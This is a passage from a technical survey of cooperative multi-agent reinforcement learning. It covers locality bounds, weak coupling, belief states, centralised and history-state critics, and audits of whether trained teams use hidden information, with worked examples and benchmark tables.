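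A larger k also makes the critic harder to learn, because the agents have to visit every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood often enough to estimate its value. With 40 combinations per warehouse, the table for a warehouse on a long path has 64,000 entries at k = 1 and about 1.6 × 10¹¹ at k = 3. On a large grid, it has about 7 × 10²⁰ entries at k = 2. Qu and colleagues estimate that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the size of the table, so a larger k improves accuracy but makes learning slower.

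### When influence fades faster than the discount factor

The derivation above assumes that a distant disturbance arrives at full strength, but in many systems it weakens on the way. For example, Qu and colleagues show that if the influence of the starting point on each agent's state and action shrinks by a factor μ < 1 per step, the decay rate improves from γ to γμ.

Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, derived a rate from the strength of the links. Let Cᵢⱼ be the largest change in the probabilities of agent i's next state that a change in agent j's current state can cause. It is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Cᵢᵢ covers changes in agent i's own state and action together. The weak-coupling condition is

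Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1 for every agent i

Under this condition, each step multiplies the effect of a disturbance by at most ρ, or by at most γρ with discounting. If γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, k = 3 is enough for an error of 0.1.

Weak coupling matters most when the team maximises its long-run average reward, because no discount factor then shrinks late effects. In a line of agents where each copies the current state of the agent on its left, a change twenty places away arrives twenty steps later at full strength. A discount factor of 0.9 would reduce its weight to 0.12, but it keeps its full weight in the average-reward Q-function. The row sums here are exactly 1, so the weak-coupling condition fails.

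Qu and colleagues argue that decay cannot hold in general for average rewards, because such problems include NP-hard ones such as graph colouring, where agents choose colours and earn a reward when they differ from all their neighbours. But the policies there ignore the state, so each agent's value depends only on itself and its direct neighbours. The example shows that the best joint policy can be hard to find even when influence is strictly local. The copying line is a clearer case of influence that does not decay.

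The warehouses do not meet this condition. If everything else is equal, two different stocks today lead to two different stocks tomorrow, so Cᵢᵢ is already 1 before the neighbours are counted. The condition is also stricter than necessary. Random transition probabilities usually break it, because it takes the worst case over all the neighbours' states, yet in the 2020 paper's tests of 100 random problems on a line of ten agents, influence generally faded with distance.

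Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, relax it by taking the policies into account. Suppose agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action. In the worst case, the link is as strong as it can be. But if agent 1 chooses almost the same action whatever its state, a change in its state barely reaches agent 2. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore bound the influence between agents by the matrix

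H = Eˢ + Eᵃ Π

where Eˢ measures how strongly current states affect next states, Eᵃ how strongly actions do, and Π how strongly each policy reacts to states. Influence fades if the spectral radius of H, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. The spectral radius can be below 1 even if some row sums are not. For example, if agent 1 affects agent 2 but not the reverse, and the three nonzero entries of H are all 0.6, one row sum is 1.2 but the spectral radius is 0.6.

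With discounting, the decay factor per link is γ times the spectral radius. For γ = 0.99 and a spectral radius of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that influence falls to 1 per cent after about 7 links, compared with about 458 if the decay comes from the discount factor alone.

Learning can change Π. For policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), the entries of Π are at most L/(2τ), where L here is how much an agent's scores can change with the state. A higher temperature τ makes the policies more random and keeps influence more local, but it lowers reward, as the entropy remedy does. Chakraborty and colleagues show how agents can compute a bound on distant influence by passing messages over k links. However, their policy-improvement step uses values that no agent can compute locally in general, so the method is not yet a decentralised learning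 algorithm.

### Three sources of error

Critic tables become too large long before k reaches the values in the general bound. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with linear critics, which describe each neighbourhood by a fixed number of features. For average rewards and weakly coupled agents, they proved that with suitably shrinking step sizes the smallest expected squared gradient over T steps is of the order of

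T^(−(1−a)) + ε² + ρ^(2(k+1))

The first term is the learning error. The theorem requires a to be above 3/4, so halving this term takes more than sixteen times as many steps. The term ε² is the feature error, which remains if no weighted sum of the features matches the truncated value. The last term is the truncation error. A larger k reduces it but can increase the feature error, because the same number of features has to describe more agents.

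Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a network of machines that need maintenance. Each machine is healthy (h = 1) or not (h = 0), and its agent decides whether to intervene (a = 1) or not (a = 0). The reward is h − 0.2a. The probability of being healthy at the next step is

0.05 + 0.03h + 0.01a + 0.05h̄ + 0.75m̄

kept between 0.05 and 0.95, where h̄ is the neighbours' average health and m̄ is the share of neighbours that intervened in the previous step. An intervention costs an agent 0.2 and does almost nothing for its own machine, but it greatly helps the neighbours two steps later. If every agent always intervenes, the formula gives a long-run reward of about 0.68 per agent. If none does, it gives about 0.05.

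The experiment used paths and grids with between 8 and 64 agents and 3,000 training steps. Each figure is the average reward per agent over twelve runs:

| Network and critic | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 16 features | 0.057 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.392 |
| Path, full table | 0.057 | 0.369 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Grid, 8 features | 0.058 | 0.625 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Grid, 64 features | 0.058 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
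| Grid, full table | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

At k = 0 the agents learn not to intervene, which suits each agent's own reward but is bad for the team. At k = 1 each agent's update includes its neighbours' values, and with enough features nearly all the teams learn to cooperate. Raising k further brings no benefit here, since an intervention directly helps only the adjacent machines. It does harm with 16 features on a path, while with 32 features every k from 1 to 3 reaches about 0.676. The full tables do poorly because 3,000 steps are too few to fill them. At k = 3 on a large grid, the neighbourhood's states alone have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

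The averages can obscure the fact that some runs succeeded and others failed. On the largest grid, with 32 features and k = 2, the mean over three runs was 0.263, which is what one cooperative team and two teams that never intervene would produce.

The experiment shows that the trade-off can occur but not how common it is, because Zhang and colleagues screened five versions of the environment and kept the one in which intermediate values of k had the largest advantage. The environment also falls outside their theorem, although they describe it as at the boundary of the weak-coupling condition. An agent's action fully determines its own record of that action, which contributes 1 to the row sum, and the agent's neighbours contribute another 0.8. The condition of Chakraborty and colleagues fits the environment better. Under a policy of always intervening, Π is zero and the row sums of H are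 only 0.83, so influence fades once the team has learned to cooperate.

### Where the approach breaks down

Hubs are the most obvious problem. If one warehouse supplies all the others, its neighbourhood at k = 1 is the entire network. At k = 2, every other warehouse's neighbourhood is too. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that in dense networks the complexity again grows exponentially with the number of agents.

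Long-range links have a similar effect. A few direct routes between distant parts of a grid shorten many paths, so each neighbourhood contains far more agents for the same k. If the graph omits a route because the designer does not know about it, the bound no longer applies, because a disturbance can arrive sooner than the graph implies.

Even without hubs, many weak influences can add up. If each agent has up to Δ neighbours, the number of agents at distance k can grow as fast as (Δ − 1)^k. When (Δ − 1)ρ is 1 or more, some results in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) therefore require influence to decay faster than the discount factor guarantees. With ρ = 0.9, three neighbours per agent are enough to cross this threshold.

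The model assumes that agents' next states are independent given the current states and actions, and shared shocks break this assumption. A one-step shock to all warehouses does little damage to the decay argument, since it can hit both copies of the network in the same way. But if a heatwave raises demand everywhere for weeks and no agent observes the weather directly, high demand at a warehouse fifty links away is evidence of high demand here tomorrow, and this evidence does not weaken with distance. Adding the weather to the model as an extra agent would restore independence, but that agent would be linked to every other agent.

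Strong coupling leaves a discounted team with only the weak general bound and an average-reward team with no general guarantee.

### Wider policies, changed conditions and exact decompositions

Policies that also use the neighbours' states can coordinate better, but they can spread influence faster. Suppose warehouse B can see the stock of warehouse C. A change in C's stock alters what B ships, which alters A's stock at the next step, so the change travels two links in one step. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* proves that when policies use states up to p links away, the guaranteed decay rate weakens from γ to γ^(1/(p+1)). For γ = 0.9 and p = 1, the k needed for an error of 0.1 rises from 43 to 87. The result also covers continuous states and actions, such as stock levels that are not whole numbers.

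*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) extends exponential decay to teams that must satisfy constraints. Each agent's value includes a penalty for violations, and the agent can still estimate this value from its neighbourhood. As with unconstrained teams, the exponent in the bound depends on how far away each agent's policy draws information from.

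Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Meets Locality*, reduce the critic's input from a neighbourhood. Their method, GSAC, first learns which variables directly affect which others. It then works backwards from an agent's reward, keeping the variables that affect the reward, then the variables that affect those one step earlier, and so on for k steps. At k = 1, warehouse A's critic would keep its neighbours' stocks but drop their demands, which take another step to affect A. The error bound is 2r̄γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ), twice the bound for ordinary truncation.

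GSAC also transfers policies to new conditions. It trains on several versions of a network that differ in a few hidden parameters, and gives the policy estimates of these parameters as input. In a new version, the agents estimate the parameters from a few trajectories and adapt without retraining from scratch. On two benchmarks, GSAC adapted faster than both conventional adaptation methods and learning from scratch. However, it assumes that which variables affect which stays the same in every version. Its guarantee therefore does not cover a warehouse network with new routes, although GSAC can handle one whose demand behaves differently.

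Syed and Bai avoid truncation error when the couplings are known. They trace an agent's reward back through the state, observation and reward graphs to find every agent that could affect it within the time horizon. These agents form the value dependency set, and Syed and Bai prove that Qᵢ depends only on their states and actions. The set can stay small if influence runs one way. If stock moves only from warehouse 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, and each warehouse sees only itself, the value of warehouse 3 depends only on the first three warehouses, however long the chain is.

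In Syed and Bai's heated building, by contrast, adjacent rooms affect each other, so over a long horizon each room's set includes every room connected to it. For such dense sets, they go back to cutting off the distant part of the network. In their tests on warehouses and heating, learning converged faster with this approximation than with the exact set when there were many agents. They have no convergence guarantee for either version.

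## Memory, beliefs and training with extra information

In most consensus and neighbourhood methods, an agent chooses its actions from what it currently sees, but its earlier observations often contain clues about the parts of the state it can't see.

### What a recurrent policy stores

In *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) compare training methods on a simulated recycling task where each robot sees only its own battery level. A robot can collect a small item alone, but a large one takes two robots at once, so trying for it makes sense only if the teammate has enough charge. The robot has to estimate that charge from its own history. The robots didn't learn to do this under any of the methods and settled for small items, which they could collect without remembering anything.

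The history grows at every step, so a policy needs a summary of fixed size. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, the memory z, and updates it from the last action and the new observation:

z(t) = u( z(t−1), a(t−1), o(t) )

The policy then chooses its action using only z(t). Training adjusts u by tracing the policy's learning signal back through earlier steps, as Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*. The memory therefore comes to hold whatever helps the policy act, which may be much less than a description of the hidden state.

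In their own test, one drone uses an onboard camera to chase another, which often leaves the camera's view. The pursuer's memory holds 256 numbers. Training carries the signal back through 16 steps, or 0.64 seconds of flight, so nothing directly trains the network to remember anything for longer.

### Updating a belief by hand

The numbers in a recurrent memory have no fixed meaning, whereas those in a belief are the probabilities of the hidden states. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side, left or right, with probability 0.85. To update its belief, the agent multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the new signal in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

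Before listening, the agent gives each side a probability of 0.5. After hearing "left" once, it gives the left side 0.85. After hearing "left" again, it gives the left side

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97

If the second signal were "right", the belief would return to 0.5. If the tiger could change sides between signals with probability 0.1, the agent would first lower its belief from 0.85 to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the second "left" would raise it to 0.95.

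With a teammate, this one number is no longer enough, because the agent also needs probabilities for what the teammate has heard. After agent 1 has heard "left" twice, its full belief is:

| What agent 2 has heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" twice | 0.7007 | 0.0007 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.2473 | 0.0077 |
| "Right" twice | 0.0218 | 0.0218 |

In Lyu and colleagues' version, the team earns 20 if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's, and loses 100 if they open different doors. When one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team earns 9 if the door is safe and loses 101 if it is the tiger's. Suppose agent 1 is 97 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the left-hand door, and opens the right-hand one. The team then earns 11.1 on average if agent 2 opens a door only when its two signals agree, but loses 0.9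 on average if agent 2 always acts on its latest signal.

The table also grows quickly. After each agent has received t signals, agent 2 could have any of 2ᵗ histories, so agent 1 needs 2 × 2ᵗ probabilities, or 2,048 after ten signals. With sixteen listeners, each agent would need about 3 × 10⁴⁵ probabilities after ten signals. Once the agents' actions affect what happens next, these probabilities depend on the teammates' policies, which change during learning.

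### Learning a belief from labelled states

*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) presents a two-stage method in which networks learn to estimate the state from only one agent's history.

In the first stage, the agents act at random and record their histories together with the true state. Each agent uses these records to train a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses the state and the history into a short random code. The decoder reconstructs the state from the history and the code, and returns a best guess and its uncertainty. Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises codes that deviate from a fixed distribution. Afterwards the agent discards the encoder, draws several codes at random, decodes each one and averages the outputs to obtain its belief.

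In the second stage, each agent learns alone from its current observation and its belief, without messages or the true state. The learning rule extends I2Q, one of the methods for fixing independent learning, and requires a shared reward and a deterministic environment. The convergence proof for I2Q also assumes that every agent sees the state, so it does not cover this version.

Pritz and Leung compared the method with recurrent versions of I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning on four grid tasks, with three runs each. In the Oracle task, only one of three treasures has any value, and visiting the fourth corner reveals, for a single step, which one it is. The belief is highly uncertain and centres on a point between the three treasures before the visit, then shifts to the correct one. The method achieved higher final returns than both alternatives in this task and in two others, where agents gather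 treasures or look for keys and an exit. But the alternatives never had labelled states, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the belief model and how much from the extra data.

The fourth task shows that such a belief can miss what agents reveal through their movements. Ten agents move across a honeycomb-shaped field, and only two have information about which reward sites give larger rewards. The other eight could infer this from where those two go. But the belief model was trained on random movements, which reveal nothing about the rewards, and the method did poorly, as did both alternatives. Retraining the belief model on data from the policies as they improve might help, but each agent would then need labelled states throughout learning.

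### Pooling beliefs with neighbours

If agents can exchange messages, they can combine their evidence about the state. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, they do this by social learning. Each agent k knows the likelihood Lₖ(o | s), the probability of each of its observations o in each global state s. At every learning step, it updates its belief μₖ in two moves:

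ψₖ(s) ∝ Lₖ(o | s) · μₖ(s)^(1−σ)

μₖ(s) ∝ ∏ⱼ ψⱼ(s)^(cⱼₖ)

The first line is the update from the tiger problem, with a power 1 − σ that makes old evidence count for less. In the second line, the agent takes a weighted geometric average of its own and its neighbours' results, with weights cⱼₖ. It then treats the most probable state as the true one and uses it in an actor-critic method whose agents also average their critics. Agents exchange beliefs once before each learning step, whereas in earlier work they did so many times.

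A larger σ lets the agents notice a change of state sooner but makes them easier to mislead. Suppose there are two states, every agent's signals are 85 per cent reliable, and the signals have long been unanimous and correct. If the state changes and the new signals are again unanimous and correct, the agents take seven steps to notice the change with σ = 0.1 and two with σ = 0.3. But they cannot tell a run of unanimous false signals from a change of state, so with σ = 0.3 two rounds of such signals are enough to mislead them.

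The method therefore suits states that change slowly. If ε measures the rate of change, the long-run probability of picking the wrong state is at most about a constant times ε log(1/ε). For every pair of states, at least one agent's observations must help to distinguish them. Under further assumptions, the paper proves that the learned parameters stay within a finite expected distance of those the same algorithm would learn if it knew the state. The proof does not establish the paper's conclusion that this distance can be made arbitrarily small in slowly changing environments, because its bound on the accumulated error contains a constant that remains as ε approaches zero.

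In the test, a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left, and each piston detects the ball only when it is directly above or one place away. The estimated position was usually right except just after the ball had moved. The rewards came close to those of agents that knew the position, and closer when the ball moved less often. The paper does not compare the method with recurrent policies or independent learners, so the test shows that the estimate is good enough for this task but not that pooling beliefs beats simpler methods.

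A belief needs one entry for every global state, so with sixteen warehouses and ten stock levels each, it would need 10¹⁶ entries even without counting demand. The warehouse agents would also have to keep exchanging beliefs after training, because their policies take the pooled estimate as input.

### Learning a team value in the dark

Varela and colleagues avoid both drawbacks in DNA-MARL, in which neighbouring agents average their critics' training targets. The agents exchange neither observations nor beliefs and communicate only between training episodes. The links in the communication network can change at random from one round to the next.

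The averaging corrects each agent's objective, but it doesn't reveal the state. Agent i's critic V(oᵢ) can learn only the team's average return over all states consistent with the observation oᵢ. The policy update uses the difference yᵢ − V(oᵢ), where the averaged target yᵢ includes the rewards that other agents received at that step. If warehouse A ships a unit and B avoids a shortage, A's target rises and A becomes more likely to ship whenever it sees the same stock and demand. A still can't learn to ship only when B is short, unless A's observations contain some information about B's stock.

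The results suggest that training agents on the right objective often helps more than giving them the missing information. Besides the three tasks reported earlier, Varela and colleagues tested two easier foraging tasks. DNA-MARL scored 0.93 and 0.75 on these, compared with 0.96 and 0.76 for a central critic that saw all the observations and 0.89 and 0.69 for independent learners. In the task where two agents guard a landmark, DNA-MARL scored 17.68, the central critic 17.39 and independent learners 16.30.

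### Training with a central critic

As *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, centralised training with decentralised execution aims to ease the coordination problems that arise when each agent holds only part of the information. In the actor-critic version:

1. All agents act in a simulator, each using only its own history.
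2. The trainer records the global state, the joint action and the team's reward at every step.
3. It trains a critic to predict the team's return from this global information.
4. It makes an agent's action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse.
5. After training, it discards the critic and keeps the local policies.

Other methods split the team's value into one part for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) learn functions Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) whose sum approximates the team's value, so that after training each agent can maximise its own part. In many problems, no such sum can represent the team's value exactly. In the matching game, the two matching pairs are worth 2 and 1, a total of 3, and the two mismatched pairs total 0, but any sum of individual values would make these totals equal. QMIX is more flexible and allows any combination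 that never falls when one agent's value rises. It can't represent the matching game exactly either, because which action is better for one agent depends on what the other chooses.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a central critic, which sees all the agents' histories, gives the same policy gradient on average as a local critic, which sees only one agent's history, if both have learned the correct values. In the matching game, suppose agent 2 chooses action *a* half the time. A local critic values agent 1's choice of *a* at 1. A central critic values it at 2 when agent 2 also chooses *a* and at 0 otherwise, which again averages 1. Agents trained with a central critic therefore fall into the same trap as independent learners, and their updates are noisier. However, values can be easier to learn with global information,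 since a local critic has to readjust whenever a teammate changes its policy.

### How a state-only critic can mislead

Many central critics take only the global state as input, which is usually shorter than a history and contains the truth. Lyu and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can push policies in the wrong direction. For policies with memory, the correct gradient is

∇ᵢJ = E[ ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(h, a) ]

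where h is the joint history of all the agents. A state-only critic replaces Q(h, a) with Q(s, a). This does no harm if Q(h, a) equals the average of Q(s, a) over the states that are possible after h. But Q(s, a) is itself an average over all the histories that lead to s, including histories in which the agents know much more or much less than they do after h.

An example with one agent is enough to show the effect. A prize lies behind the left or the right door with equal probability. At step 1, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of seeing where the prize is, and otherwise sees nothing. At step 2, it can stop and earn 0, or go on to step 3, where it opens a door and earns 10 for the prize or loses 20 for the wrong door. It opens the correct door if it has seen the prize and otherwise has to guess.

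Going on is worth 10 to an informed agent and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 to an uninformed one. The state contains only the step and the prize's position, not what the agent has seen. If the agent is equally likely to go on in both cases, a state-only critic values going on at (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, whichever door hides the prize. Since 2.5 is more than 0, training makes even the uninformed agent more likely to go on. An agent that always goes on earns 2.5 on average, while one that stops when uninformed earns 5. More data would not help, because 2.5 is the correct average for the state.

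The error disappears if each agent reacts only to its latest observation and the state fully determines that observation. It is small if what the agents have seen hardly affects their returns. In the StarCraft combat benchmark, for example, distant units rarely affect an agent's decisions, and state-only critics did best overall in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The policy gradient also stays unbiased if the algorithm uses measured returns and subtracts the critic's value of the state only to reduce noise.

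### Giving the critic the history as well

A history-state critic takes both the history h and the state s as input. In the example, it gives going on a value of 10 after a history in which the agent saw the prize and −5 after one in which it did not. Averaging Q(h, s, a) over the states possible after h always gives Q(h, a), so the gradient is correct on average if the critic has learned the true values for the current policies.

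Giving the critic the state as well as the history adds noise. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a barista who must serve coffee or tea without knowing which the customer prefers, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. The expected reward for serving tea is 0 given only the history, but 1 or −1 given the state as well, although the barista can't act on the difference. In practice, the benefit of adding the state often outweighs the noise. Over 20 runs per method, the history-state critic did better than critics with only the state or only the history in the tiger problem, a box-pushing task and a cleaning task. All three tasks require agents to gather information or keep track of teammates.

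A history-state critic normally needs its own recurrent network. Louette and colleagues proved that it can use the policy's memory z instead. The policy's next action depends on the history only through z. The next state depends on the current state s and the action, the next observation depends on the next state, and the new memory depends on the old one, the action and the observation. The pair (s, z) therefore determines the probabilities of everything that follows. The memory alone is not enough, because two histories can produce the same memory while the hidden states differ.

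In the drone chase, with 20 runs per critic, this version learned faster than the ordinary history-state critic and at least matched its final return. It slightly outperformed a state-only critic when a wall could hide the target, but had no advantage in an open arena. Only the pursuer was learning in these runs. By the same reasoning, a critic for a team would need every agent's memory, since each teammate's next action depends on its own memory.

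*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to critics that receive any extra signal that depends on the state, and found that well-chosen signals can match or beat the full state. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains that adding the state as an input helps a linear critic because the critic can then distinguish situations that look the same in the agent's memory.

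### When the extra information disappears

The loss of information after training is most damaging when local policies copy a central one. In the teacher-student approach, as *ACPO* (2026) describes it, a joint policy controls all the agents during training, and the trainer then distils it into separate local policies. In the example of the rescuers with 80 per cent reliable signals, a teacher that sees the victim always sends both through the correct door and scores 10. Each student sees only its own signal, so it can best copy the teacher by entering the indicated door 80 per cent of the time. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, two such students average −5.1, whereas two rescuers who ignore their signals and always use the same door average 0.

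A central critic is less risky because the policies act only on local data, even during training, and never receive the extra information. If the critic's values are correct and include the history, the average gradient equals the gradient of the return the team will get in use. The remaining problems are the bias of state-only critics and the added noise in the gradient.

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related case, in which the agents' critics exchange messages during training but the policies never do. They proved that the gradient is at least as noisy as with a central critic. To reduce the noise, they subtracted a baseline that depends on the messages. They also added a penalty that keeps the policies consistent with what the critics have learned. With both changes, two existing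 methods had less noisy gradients and performed better in StarCraft and traffic-junction tasks.

In *TANDEM*, Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026) try to train policies on the information they will have when deployed. Their critic makes two estimates of how much better an action was than expected, a central one from the global state and a local one from only what the agent currently sees. The policy learns from the local estimate if the two have the same sign. If their signs differ, a gate mixes in the central estimate, with more weight for larger disagreements. For example, if the local estimate is +0.5, the central one is −1, and their product is of typical size for the batch, the central estimate gets a weight of about 0.76 and the policy learns from a value of −0.64.

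Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested the method on nine versions of three tasks, in which agents search for targets, take samples with noisy sensors, or fight fires while agents and fires come and go. They scored the trained policies on 100 new episodes without the critic. The table compares the method with two simplified variants and with MAPPO, a standard method that uses a central critic and the same rule for updating policies:

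| Task | TANDEM | Central estimate only | Local estimate only | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, small map | 3.70 | 4.12 | 3.81 | 2.63 |
| Search, larger map | 6.91 | 9.10 | 7.14 | 5.48 |
| Sampling, high noise | 37.79 | 36.92 | 36.71 | 31.68 |
| Fires, moderate change | 290.1 | 288.0 | 272.6 | 251.5 |
| Fires, rapid change | 306.6 | 298.0 | 309.8 | 315.3 |

TANDEM had the highest score among the seven published methods in eight of the nine versions, but the evidence for the gate itself is weak because TANDEM did not do significantly better than both simplified variants in any version. On the larger search map, the policies that learned only from the central estimate did best by a wide margin, even though they didn't have that estimate during testing.

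Much of the lead over MAPPO may come from the design of the critic network. In two control versions, where the gate never opens, TANDEM still beat MAPPO by 41.16 to 39.19 and by 48.00 to 42.40. Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave a comparison with matched networks to future work. They also trained each method only once per task, so the 100 episodes measure how good those particular policies are but can't show how reliably each method produces policies of that quality.

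TANDEM's policies have no memory, since each acts only on its current observation and the agent's identity. In the search task, an agent can't see which targets the team has already found, but a recurrent policy could keep track of some that the agent found itself.

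## Tests of whether trained teams use hidden information

TANDEM's memoryless policies scored highest on most of their benchmark tasks, although no agent could see the whole system. A high score on a partially observable task therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents inferred the hidden state. The current observation may be enough to act well, or the agents may have learned a routine that works whatever the hidden state is.

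### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined how trained teams behave in 37 widely used test scenarios. They trained recurrent and memoryless policies with both MAPPO and its counterpart IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic, and used 10 random seeds. In the five original Overcooked scenarios, where every agent sees the full state, they used only IPPO.

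Most of their measures use mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a warehouse ships stock on half of all days, and its stock level alone decides whether it does, the stock level carries one bit of information about the action. If the warehouse ignores its stock level, the mutual information is zero. The audit covers five questions:

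- Memory: do recurrent policies earn more than memoryless ones trained with the same algorithm and seed?
- History: does an agent's past help to predict its action, beyond what its current observation reveals?
- Teammate's information: does what one agent has seen and done help to predict another's action, beyond the other agent's own history and current observation?
- Synchronous coordination: do two agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other, beyond what their current observations explain?
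- Temporal coordination: does one agent's past help to predict another's next action, beyond the other agent's own past?

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated quantities. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. They counted a form of dependence as present if the original estimate exceeded the average for the shuffled data. A scenario counted as having that dependence if even one agent met this test under one training method. For memory, they also required a statistically significant increase in return.

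| Test suite | Scenarios | Memory raises return | Teammate's information helps prediction | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX (StarCraft-style combat), original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (agents control parts of one robot) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
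| Overcooked (shared kitchen) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The estimates showed dependence on history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16. Agents can retain information about the past that adds nothing useful to what they currently see. In the original Overcooked, for example, agents don't need memory because nothing is hidden from them.

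Not all of the other 21 scenarios can be solved without memory. A recurrent policy can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is never worse than the best memoryless one. Yet in one robot task the recurrent policies earned a median of 1,028 points less, which must be a failure of training. In Hanabi, where players see their teammates' cards but not their own, Tessera and colleagues also attribute the lack of a significant gain from memory to the algorithms' failure to use it.

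The count of 26 is weaker evidence than it appears. If each agent acts only on its own history and makes any random choices independently, then once that history is known, nothing a teammate has seen can improve a prediction of the agent's action, and the exact value of this measure is zero in every scenario. The estimate can still be positive because the estimator accounts imperfectly for a long history. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history.

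The estimates may still show how closely an agent's actions track things its teammates also know. They exceeded the baseline in one of the five original Overcooked scenarios and in nine of eleven in Overcooked V2, whose designers deliberately hid information from some agents. However, the estimates do not show that agents act on facts only a teammate has seen.

Tessera and colleagues point out that their measures describe the policies that these algorithms learned, not what the tasks require. A stronger algorithm could use memory better in Hanabi, or find a shortcut in a task where memory now seems essential. The measures also capture statistical dependence, not cause and effect.

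### Conventions that replace observation

*SMACv2* (2022) showed that policies could solve many maps of the original StarCraft combat benchmark using only the time step, without the agents' observations. The redesigned maps randomise starting positions and require agents to infer important information that their teammates hold. A recurrent network can count time steps, so better performance with memory doesn't prove that agents infer hidden states.

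A team's rank on such a benchmark may also be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that many algorithms that lead in StarCraft and simulated football can do worse than standard methods on purely cooperative tasks without opponents.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, had already shown in a small game how agents come to ignore what they see. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did at the previous step, except for some "blind" agents that receive no observations. After training the agents with IPPO, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of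 the four with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions.

| Policy | Score with training partners | Score with two new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because the team had learned a convention. If all four agents always choose action 2 and predict action 2, every prediction is correct, so this is a good policy for the task.

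The networks could learn to use observations when they had to. In another experiment, two of the partners followed fixed cycles from the start of training, beginning each episode at a random point in the cycle. Recurrent agents learned to recognise the cycles, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed.

The earlier rescuer example shows why a convention can withstand sensor noise but fail with a new partner. With a penalty of 20 for splitting up, two rescuers who always enter the left-hand door average 0 no matter how unreliable their signals are. If they follow their signals instead, their average falls from −0.4 to −4.4 when reliability drops from 80 to 70 per cent.

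Suppose another pair has learned always to enter the right-hand door, and the two pairs swap one member. The partners in each new pair enter different doors every time and score −20. Rescuers who follow their signals could swap partners and still average −0.4.

The 2026 audit includes a limited test of the first half of this argument. Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations of memoryless agents in two particle tasks, and returns fell further in the task where actions depended more strongly on observations. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the test didn't involve new partners.

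### Language-model teams that leave facts unshared

Language models can exchange facts in words, but a team of them still has to share the ones that matter to its decision. Psychologists study this problem in human groups with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one by combining facts scattered among its members.

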